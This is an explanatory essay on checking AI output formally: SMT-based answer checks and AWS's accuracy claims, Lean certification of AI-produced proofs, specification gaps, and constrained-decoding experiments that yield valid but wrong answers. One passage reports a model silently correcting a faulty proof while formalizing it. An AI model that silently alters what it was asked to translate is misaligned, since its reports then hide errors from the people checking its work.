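The solver is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. It takes a set of formulas and looks for values that make them all true, or proves that no such values exist. To test an answer, it can look for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. The service returns Valid if there is no such case, Invalid if the conclusion can never be true under the rules and premises, Satisfiable if the conclusion could be either true or false, and Impossible if the premises themselves contradict the rules.

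An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and sold in packs of five at $0.60 per credit. Using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and it answers no.

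| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.125 = $32.125 |
| Money spent with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The senior can get in by buying credits, but loses part of the discount. The solver found both this case and the one where the senior doesn't buy credits, so it returned Satisfiable, which means the chatbot's "no" is possible under the rules but doesn't follow from them. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, labeled the "no" valid.

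The solver's logic and arithmetic are reliable, but its result applies only to the translated rules and answer. By default, the service approves an answer only if three models' translations agree. The solver can prove that they agree even if they use different formulas, but it cannot detect a misreading that all three models share.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" but does not define accuracy or name a test. AWS repeated the wording in November 2025, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertises "up to 99% accuracy".

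The closest published figure is what An and colleagues call soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. They measured it on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each pair three times. Nobody had corrected the translated policies.

| | Approved as Valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

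The service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%. But those 10 were about one in eighteen of the 179 answers it approved. It also recognized only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers (14.9%), and 42.4% of its decisions were correct.

A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. The figure also depends on how many bad answers the check receives, so a check that approved everything would reach 99% if only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong. This "soundness" is a measured rate, whereas a guard that is sound in Amer and colleagues' sense would have approved none of the 558 other answers.

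An and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that operators want to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. They treat answers the service doesn't approve as ones to revise or pass to a person, and they report the low recognition rate openly. This approach is reasonable for a bank that can handle many referrals. But it doesn't justify the phrase "accuracy at detecting correct responses", which suggests that the service recognizes 99 of every 100 correct responses, when it recognized 15 of every 100 in this test.

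Keeping wrong approvals this low takes both the solver and the agreement requirement. With only one translation, the service made 27 wrong approvals and recognized 28.0% of the valid answers. When three language model calls judged the answers directly and had to agree, they made 30 wrong approvals and recognized 32.4%. The solver also shows which rules led to a verdict, so people can find and correct a bad rule.

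Such corrections helped in a small study of the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy begins with a broad rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The translation missed this connection and produced two separate rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible.

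Both rules applied to a passenger whom the airline had turned away from a flight that operated. The service returned Impossible for a correct answer about this passenger, and the reviewers could see from the two rules what to repair.

Some problems were in the original policy. It says passengers may get a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but does not make clear whether those who take the delayed flight can claim one. A solver can work with either reading, but only the airline can decide which one it meant.

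After reviewers spent several hours making corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and none of 18 invalid ones, down from two. Eighteen cases are too few to show that wrong approvals have become rare. Even if the service wrongly approved 15% of invalid answers, it would approve none in a set of 18 about one time in twenty. The reviewers had also used about two thirds of the test cases while making their corrections.

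A Valid result covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may find the sentence valid. The service returns its findings but doesn't block anything, so the operator's software has to decide whether to send the answer.

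### How Lean certifies a proof

Mathematics suits this kind of check better than refund policies do, because the rules for a valid proof are already exact. In Lean, the language used for the LeanGuard and Tether proofs, every statement corresponds to a type, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A, then a proof of B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it with the two parts swapped. Lean's kernel checks that the result has the right type. If the function returns the pair unswapped, the kernel rejects it because there is a proof of A where the type requires a proof of B.

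Long proofs consist of many small steps. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel's result is the same whether a proof was written by a mathematician, a language model or a program that generates random text. The undecidability of arithmetic truth is not an obstacle, because the kernel does not have to find the proof.

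The kernel is also a program and can contain mistakes. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an analysis of one such mistake, a soundness bug, which can let a kernel accept a false proof. Checking a proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, makes a false proof unlikely to be accepted.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts review additions to it.

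The certification answers four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean:

1. Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it sixteen months before the proof appeared, so they could not have adapted it to Alpöge's argument.
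2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

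The third question guards against a file that calls its main theorem "Riemann hypothesis" but quietly changes a definition on which the theorem depends. One of the tools, Comparator, takes a file with the intended statement, a file with the solution and a list of permitted axioms, according to the package site Reservoir. The list matters because anyone can prove anything in Lean by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, but the kernels produced the verdicts.

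The communities also guarded against malicious code. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so the checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only the proof.

After all this, people had to understand only the statement, not the 17 million lines, however strange those lines were. The statement is short and uses definitions that Mathlib's reviewers had already examined.

### The classification of finite simple groups

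In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a formal proof of a theorem with a much longer statement, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

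The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for this step and proved it another way. The classification theorem itself held up. Mathematicians had relied on it for decades, but checking it with the kernel exposed gaps they had missed, because the kernel requires a proof of every step, however widely accepted.

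The statement is harder to check than the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Xena, it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including definitions of sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

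This is good evidence, but mainly against definitions that are too narrow. If a wrong definition had left a real sporadic group off the list, the theorem would have been false and no valid proof could exist. A definition loose enough to cover extra groups would make the theorem weaker than intended but still true. Lean would accept a proof of it, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines.

### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

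Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A short Lean version that looks right is false because it lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

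A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the conditions accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet them, so the statement would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

The formal theorem may also differ from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena looked at 290 theorems with such code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could easily assume that it did.

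Even when the theorem is the right one, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the faulty version equals −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it silently corrected the factors and returned a valid proof.

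Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and so proves less. The code also reaches another bound by a different argument from the paper's. They argue that the code does not certify the paper's intermediate steps, though they accept that it shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. A mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate therefore has only the paper to support it.

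They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still agree on what a particular statement means, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Narrowing the specification gap

The specification gap is wider outside mathematics. Number theorists already agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but the people who wrote a company policy may never have decided what a sentence in it means. In that case, there is no intended meaning for even a perfect translator to recover.

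The right translation also depends on its use. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, consider the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate it in several ways:

- Both computers must present certificates, and the request must carry a signed token for payments.
- Both computers must present certificates, and the request must come from an approved network address.
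- Both computers must present certificates.
- The request must carry valid credentials of any kind.

Either of the first two formulas implies the certificate-only formula, which implies the last. A gate that enforces the rule needs a formula at least as strict as the intended meaning, since a looser one would let violations through. A customer who relies on the rule needs a formula no stricter than the intended meaning. If the customer assumes that every request carries a payment token, but the service requires only certificates, the customer's own security may fail. A formula that doesn't exactly match the intended meaning can therefore be safe for one purpose and unsafe for the other.

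Acar and Goldweber use a solver to order the candidate formulas by strictness. To find one to enforce, their method starts with a strict formula that satisfies the rule and considers looser ones. At each step, it asks a language model whether the extra cases the looser formula allows still satisfy the rule. Suppose the service handles credit cards, and the card industry's standard requires proof of authorization for payments. Dropping the token requirement would admit requests without that proof, so the search should stop. The search can produce an unsafe gate only if the model wrongly answers "yes", because a wrong "no" stops the search early and leaves the gate stricter than necessary.

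They proved in Lean that the selected formula is safe if the language model never gives a wrong "yes". The proof cannot show that a real model meets this condition, so they also tested the method on 20 security rules from AWS. Experts judged every formula it selected to be safe. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in 25% of cases. Asking the same model one overall question about each candidate also gave an unsafe formula in 25%, and in another 30% the model rejected every candidate. On another 152 rules, they confirmed three unsafe selections by the new method, but there may be more because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

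A common alternative is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original sentence. *FOL-Proof* (2026) notes that this comparison is usually made by a language model or a rough measure of similarity. The cubic example suggests another weakness, because a model that silently corrects a mistake when translating in one direction could do the same in the other. *FOL-Proof* instead uses a deterministic program to derive the readings that a sentence's grammar allows, then a solver to test whether the translation matches one of them. The verdict is repeatable, but grammar cannot show whether the airline meant to include passengers who took the delayed flight.

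*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents a system that translates each requirement for a medical device several times. If the translations are not equivalent, the requirement may be ambiguous, and its author can rewrite it before anyone builds the device.

People also need help reading formal rules. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) report that administrators often struggle to tell whether an access policy permits exactly what they intend. Their tool describes in readable form which requests a policy allows, and uses a count of matching requests to reject descriptions that are too inaccurate. In a user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%. The reviewers still had to know what they wanted the policy to permit.

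### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the physical world. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

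Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model used to represent it. Proving that a laboratory machine will never make a DNA sequence that could harm people would require a model of how every such sequence behaves in a human body, and biologists don't have one. Social facts are at least as hard to model. To prove that the airline's assistant will never mislead a passenger, someone would have to define "mislead" and predict what each passenger will believe after reading a message.

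Supporters of the framework, including Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the paper, reply that it does not require a complete model of the world. Engineers certify bridges using simplified physics, wide safety margins and load limits. A world model can likewise include its own uncertainty and cover only a narrow task, and a monitor can switch the system to a safe fallback when the model's predictions fail. This is a good answer for a power grid or a factory robot, where engineers already have tested models of what can go wrong, but a weak one for an assistant that talks to the public, because there is no comparable model of readers from which to calculate a safety margin.

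The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The working systems closest to the framework are much smaller and cover software instead of the physical world. Tether, for example, has all three parts. Its abstract actions model what a command can do to a computer, its rules are the specification, and Lean checks the proofs. The model was still the weak part, with gaps that the developers found only by testing, even though Linux is far simpler than a laboratory or an airport and was written entirely by people.

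## Experiments on output that is valid but wrong

A schema is a much simpler specification than a world model, and software can enforce it while the language model is generating its reply. The usual method is constrained decoding, which would restrict the airline's refund assistant to its three fields. In experiments, this method nearly always produces the required form if the software accepts the schema and the reply finishes. But the content of the fields is often still wrong, and in some experiments the content got worse.

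### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding adds two steps before each draw of a token. A parser for the schema's grammar keeps track of the current position in the format. It may have just read the field name "refund_amount", for example, and now expect a number. From this parser state the decoder computes a mask, which allows a token only if the text could still become a valid output after it. The decoder then removes all other tokens and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again:

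p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the mask allows token t, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model's probabilities at the start of the refund amount are 50% for "2", 10% for "1", 30% for a quotation mark and 10% for a euro sign. Only the digits can begin a number, so Z is 0.6, and the probabilities become 83% for "2" and 17% for "1".

According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), most of the complexity in grammar-constrained decoding software comes from a mismatch between the model's tokens and the units of the grammar. One token may span several units or contain only a fragment of one.

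*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which the method guarantees a valid output. Its algorithm uses two checks. The first tests whether any continuation would make an unfinished text valid, and the second tests the finished text before the decoder returns it. If the second check is sound, every returned output is valid, even if the first check makes mistakes. The first check has to be permissive ("complete" in the paper), or it may reject a text that could have become a good answer. With a permissive first check and top-k or top-p sampling, the decoder can return every valid output that the model could have produced without the checks, with at least the same probability. For the grammars that describe nested brackets and fields, programmers can build a first check that is both sound and permissive.

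None of this guarantees an output. If the reply reaches its token limit before the last bracket, the decoder has nothing valid to return.

ChopChop also enforces some rules about meaning. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the text so far is "1+2". The decoder forbids "+" as the next token, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It allows another "2", because the text could become "1+221". For many rules about programs, no algorithm can always determine whether a valid continuation exists, even when the finished program is easy to check. For these rules, ChopChop relies on a permissive first check that allows some text with no valid continuation.

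An experiment by Nagy and colleagues shows that enforcing a grammar alone may achieve little. They asked three code models, with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, to rewrite ten short programs without changing what the programs compute, and ran each model on each program at five temperatures. When the prompt asked for bare code and the decoder enforced only the grammar, none of the 150 runs succeeded. One model wrote an English sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the grammar accepted it as a series of function calls. When the decoder also required the new program to be equivalent to the old one under a fixed list of algebraic rules, 118 runs succeeded and the other 32 ran out of tokens or time.

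### How a mask can change the answer

The mask checks only whether a valid continuation exists, not how likely it is. Suppose the airline's schema allows two reasons, "passenger_ill" and "missed_flight", and the passenger overslept. Without a constraint, 90% of the model's replies begin with "passenger". Nearly all of these continue as "passenger overslept", and only 1% continue with "_ill". The other 10% of replies begin with "missed" and always continue with "_flight".

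The mask allows both openings because each can lead to a valid code. The decoder therefore draws "passenger" 90% of the time, and then the only allowed continuation is "_ill". Without the mask, the model would produce "passenger_ill" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "missed_flight" with probability 0.1, so the false code would make up only about 8% of its valid replies.

| | "missed_flight" (true) | "passenger_ill" (false) | Invalid |
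|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10% | 0.9% | 89.1% |
| Mask | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Model's own distribution, given a valid reply | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

Masking can make a model give a false answer in the required format when it would otherwise have given a true answer in another format. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a purely formal example, a grammar for strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 can continue only with 0s. If the model considers all 17 valid strings equally likely, each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

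Grammar-aligned decoding corrects the distortion by also weighting each token by the probability that the text after it will be valid. In the refund example, this multiplies 0.9 by 0.01 and 0.1 by 1, which gives the proportions in the last row of the table. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that the exact weights are generally impractical to compute because they depend on every possible continuation. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes methods that gradually approach the right distribution. Ctrl-G instead estimates the weights with a simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model. A bad estimate can change which valid output the decoder picks, but the guarantee still holds because, as *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains, the estimate is zero wherever no valid continuation exists.

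These corrections restore the relative probabilities that the model assigns to valid outputs. If "passenger_ill" had been the model's most probable valid output from the start, it would also be the most probable under an aligned decoder.

### Retrying until the output is valid

An operator can also let the model write freely, discard invalid replies with a validator, and retry until one passes. If the attempts are independent, this produces exactly the distribution in the last row of the table, but in that example it would take about nine attempts on average.

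Most models do better than that on simple formats. Suppose 80% of replies are valid and 60% are correct, and every correct reply is valid. The chance of at least one valid reply in three attempts is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. But of every 80 valid replies only 60 are correct, so only 75% of the delivered replies are correct, however many attempts the operator allows. For a thousand requests, the expected results are:

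| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 744 |
| Valid but wrong | 200 | 248 |
| No valid reply | 200 | 8 |

The retries produce valid output for 192 requests that had failed, but 48 of those outputs are wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the other answers. An operator who tracks only validity would see the failure rate drop from 20% to under 1% but would not see that the number of wrong answers had risen by about a quarter.

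Real attempts are rarely independent. If one fifth of passengers write messages that always lead to an invalid reply, and the rest always get a valid one, three attempts give 80% of passengers a valid reply, the same as one attempt. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, make the general point that more sampling can reduce random variation but may leave a shared systematic error unchanged. Sending the validator's error message back with the next attempt, as in O'Neill's repair loop, may help with the format, but a wrong amount that passes validation produces no error message.

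The validator has to test content to raise the share of delivered replies that are correct above 75%. If a lookup in the bookings database caught half of the wrong but valid replies, 60% of attempts would produce correct replies and 10% would produce wrong ones that pass, so 86% of delivered replies would be correct.

### What small models put in valid fields

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured form and content separately. The experiment tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks such as extracting prices from a receipt or calling a function. Using greedy decoding, each model did each task once without a constraint and once with each of two constrained-decoding libraries, Outlines and XGrammar. Without a constraint, 11 to 14 of each model's 14 outputs matched the schema, and with either library all 14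 did.

Content improved too, though not all the way. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Model | No constraint | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The gains came from fixing format errors in output whose content was correct. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct, and the score rose from 0 to 1.

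The remaining errors were different. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search under every decoder, and the schema accepted this because it only required at least one call. A stricter schema could require both, but the result for Llama-3.2-1B suggests that this might achieve little. With XGrammar, that model made both calls with all the required arguments and earned a perfect score, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

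The email also shows that the scoring in the table is lenient for function calls, since it checks whether an argument is present but not whether it makes sense. With one output per task, a single failure moves a model's average by up to 7 points, so the small differences between the libraries mean little.

### When enforcing a schema costs accuracy

A larger experiment with similar models suggests the opposite. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models with under 3 billion parameters a thousand generated problems each, in five output modes, for 15,000 generations in total. The problems covered simple arithmetic, joining letters, tracking who holds an object, true-or-false logic and supplying arguments for a tool call. In one mode, the prompt asked for an answer in JSON, a common text format for labeled fields, and in another, the decoder enforced a schema that allowed only the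 answer.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and usable by a program | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

For a program that discards invalid replies, enforcing the schema reduces correct answers by only one point. It changes the errors more, because over a third of outputs failed visibly without enforcement, while nearly all the failures with enforcement passed the schema check.

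The effect of enforcement varied widely by task and model. On the arithmetic problems, it cut the share of correct answers from 32.2% to 5.3%, but usable answers rose from 3.3% to 5.3%, because most of the correct answers given without enforcement were in malformed objects. The loss was clearer on object tracking, where the models already produced valid JSON 98.7% of the time and enforcement lowered usable answers from 29.0% to 16.5%. Overall, the two Qwen models lost accuracy with enforcement, while SmolLM2-1.7B gained because it handled the format badly without it.

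In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn each of 200 calendar requests into an object with the meeting's date, time, duration, attendee and topic. The format was either requested in the prompt or enforced with a schema, and every object was valid in both modes. When the format was requested in the prompt, 91.5% of the objects would have scheduled the right meeting, compared with 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the object contained 180, which a calendar program would have accepted.

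### Is the mask to blame?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking alone cannot make a correct, valid answer less likely. Let Y be that answer. Every token of Y passes the mask, and at each step the decoder divides the token's probability by a Z of at most 1. Therefore

p′(Y) = p(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ) ≥ p(Y)

The example of the overslept passenger is consistent with the theorem. Masking left the probability of "Missed_flight" at 10%, but the other 90%, which had been mostly on invalid answers, moved entirely to false ones. The theorem does not protect against this shift because it treats invalid and false answers as equally bad. An airline would prefer an invalid answer, which its software can catch.

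The proof also holds the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning fixed, but enforcement often changes the reasoning. A model asked for JSON may still work through the problem in ordinary sentences first. If the mask applies from the first token and the schema has no field for reasoning, the model has to answer immediately. This may explain part of the results in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate), and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The first two models normally reason at length before they answer, while Llama-3.1-8B has no separate reasoning stage.

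Lost reasoning doesn't explain the calendar test, since the unconstrained outputs were already bare, valid objects. The theorem implies that if the mask had allowed every valid object and everything else had been equal, at least about 91.5% of the constrained outputs should have been right too. At least one of those conditions must have failed. The software may have enforced a narrower grammar than the schema, for instance by fixing the spacing or the order of the fields, and so excluded the layout in which the model usually got the duration right. *The Constraint Tax* itself found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which serving software enforced the schema. ChopChop's grammar was clearly too narrow. It covered only part of the TypeScript language, and enforcing it reduced the number of programs that compiled from 781 to 651 out of 1,080.

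The 43.5-point loss is real for that installation, but it is weak evidence that masking generally halves accuracy. An operator who sees such a drop should first compare the enforced grammar with the model's unconstrained output.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the matched comparison on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt and expected format, constraining both the format and the range of possible answers consistently beat unconstrained decoding. Most of the gain came from the limits on the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the schema required exactly four letters. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 60.7% to 66.1% when this constraint applied to a plain-text answer extracted from the same reasoning. They tested only schemas with one or two fields and left complex formats to future work.

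### Reason first, constrain later

In several experiments, models did better when they could reason freely before the constraint started. In a smaller study in *The Constraint Tax*, with four models and 20 examples per type of problem, 26.8% of answers were usable and correct when the enforced schema had only an answer field. Adding a field for the rationale raised this to 36.5%, and letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards raised it to 40.7%. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gain across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Writing an unconstrained draft and then generating the constrained output from it raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

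For the refund assistant, this would mean first working out what happened in unconstrained text, then filling in the three fields in constrained output. The unconstrained text uses extra tokens and has to fit within the token limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traced one implausibly low early score for Qwen3-8B to a limit that had cut off the model's reasoning.

Putting the reasoning in a separate JSON field is simpler than adding a second model call, but less dependable. In Nguyen and colleagues' letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% with such a field and 91.6% when it reasoned freely before a second call wrote the JSON. Qwen3-8B did better with the field, averaging 78.4% against 73.5% with the second call.

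### Large schemas and large models

The models in these experiments are small, and most of the formats are simple. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on more realistic documents. The models had to extract data from 35 PDF files into schemas with between 12 and 369 fields. The schema was part of the prompt in one run, and each provider's structured mode enforced it in the other.

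Enforcement reduced the number of valid outputs from 107 to 77 out of 210. Nearly all of this drop came from a 31-field résumé schema. The models had produced 26 valid résumé extractions from the prompt, but every provider's structured mode rejected the schema before the model wrote anything. Providers support only part of the schema language and limit how complex a schema may be. Neither run produced any valid outputs for the largest schema, which has 369 fields for a company's financial filings.

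Where the software accepted the schema, enforcement sometimes helped a great deal. The results for six research papers, whose long reference lists require about 25,000 tokens of output, show both effects:

| Model | Correct fields, schema in prompt | Correct fields, structured mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.2% | 9.4% |
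| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 0.0% |

The GPT models had often returned nothing when the schema was only in the prompt. In structured mode, the Claude models produced valid output only for the sports schema, so they scored zero here.

Ferguson and colleagues also report that GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. They suggest that following the grammar may leave the model less capacity to attend to the document. The evidence for this is thin, because the drop amounts to 22 fields across ten agreements with 13 fields each. An invalid extraction counts as wrong in every field, so two invalid extractions would lower accuracy by about the same amount.

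The exact failure rates are probably out of date, because models have improved since then and providers can raise their token limits. The mechanism behind the failures is likely to last longer. A model that runs short of tokens in free text can leave out a section, but a grammar with required fields forces it to continue until it completes them all or reaches the limit.

Enforcing simpler schemas seems to have little effect on the content that larger models produce. All 21 models tested in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. On 115 audio-based tasks, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 points for three commercial models. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the share of acceptable JSON fell from 86.9% to 80.8% with enforcement.

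### Constraints that encode content

Constraints help most when they contain information about the right answer. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on about a hundred requests for JSON. Every model did better with general JSON grammar enforced than with no constraint, and better still with the specific schema enforced. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* found that a constraint well matched to the task helped a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion, possibly because the larger model makes fewer of the errors that the constraint prevents.

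In Meta-Ctrl, Yidou-Weng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write plans for a simulated household robot on 100 tasks. Without constraints, 1% of the plans ran to the end. Enforcing only the syntax left this at 1%, because the plans were already mostly well formed and failed for other reasons, such as trying to put a plate into a closed dishwasher. When the decoder also tracked the state of the room and enforced the conditions for each action, every plan ran to the end, and 47% achieved the whole task.

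That required a formal description of every object and action, which is possible in a simulated kitchen. The airline can encode some of its own knowledge in the same way. If the decoder receives the passenger's booking number from the login, the schema can prevent the model from writing any other number. The schema cannot restrict the reason for the missed flight in this way if no record shows it.

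The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that schemas improve or damage content. A small model that often breaks a simple format will probably benefit from enforcement, provided it can reason first. A larger model will probably benefit little on a simple format, and on a complex one the result may depend mainly on whether the provider's software accepts the schema. Models differ enough that an operator should run the same requests with and without enforcement and count the valid but wrong outputs in both.

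### Guesses in the right format

Some wrong content has nothing to do with the decoder. When a model lacks a fact, it can decline to answer or guess, and a guessed date has the same form as a true one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

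wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%, although 20% of all its responses are wrong.

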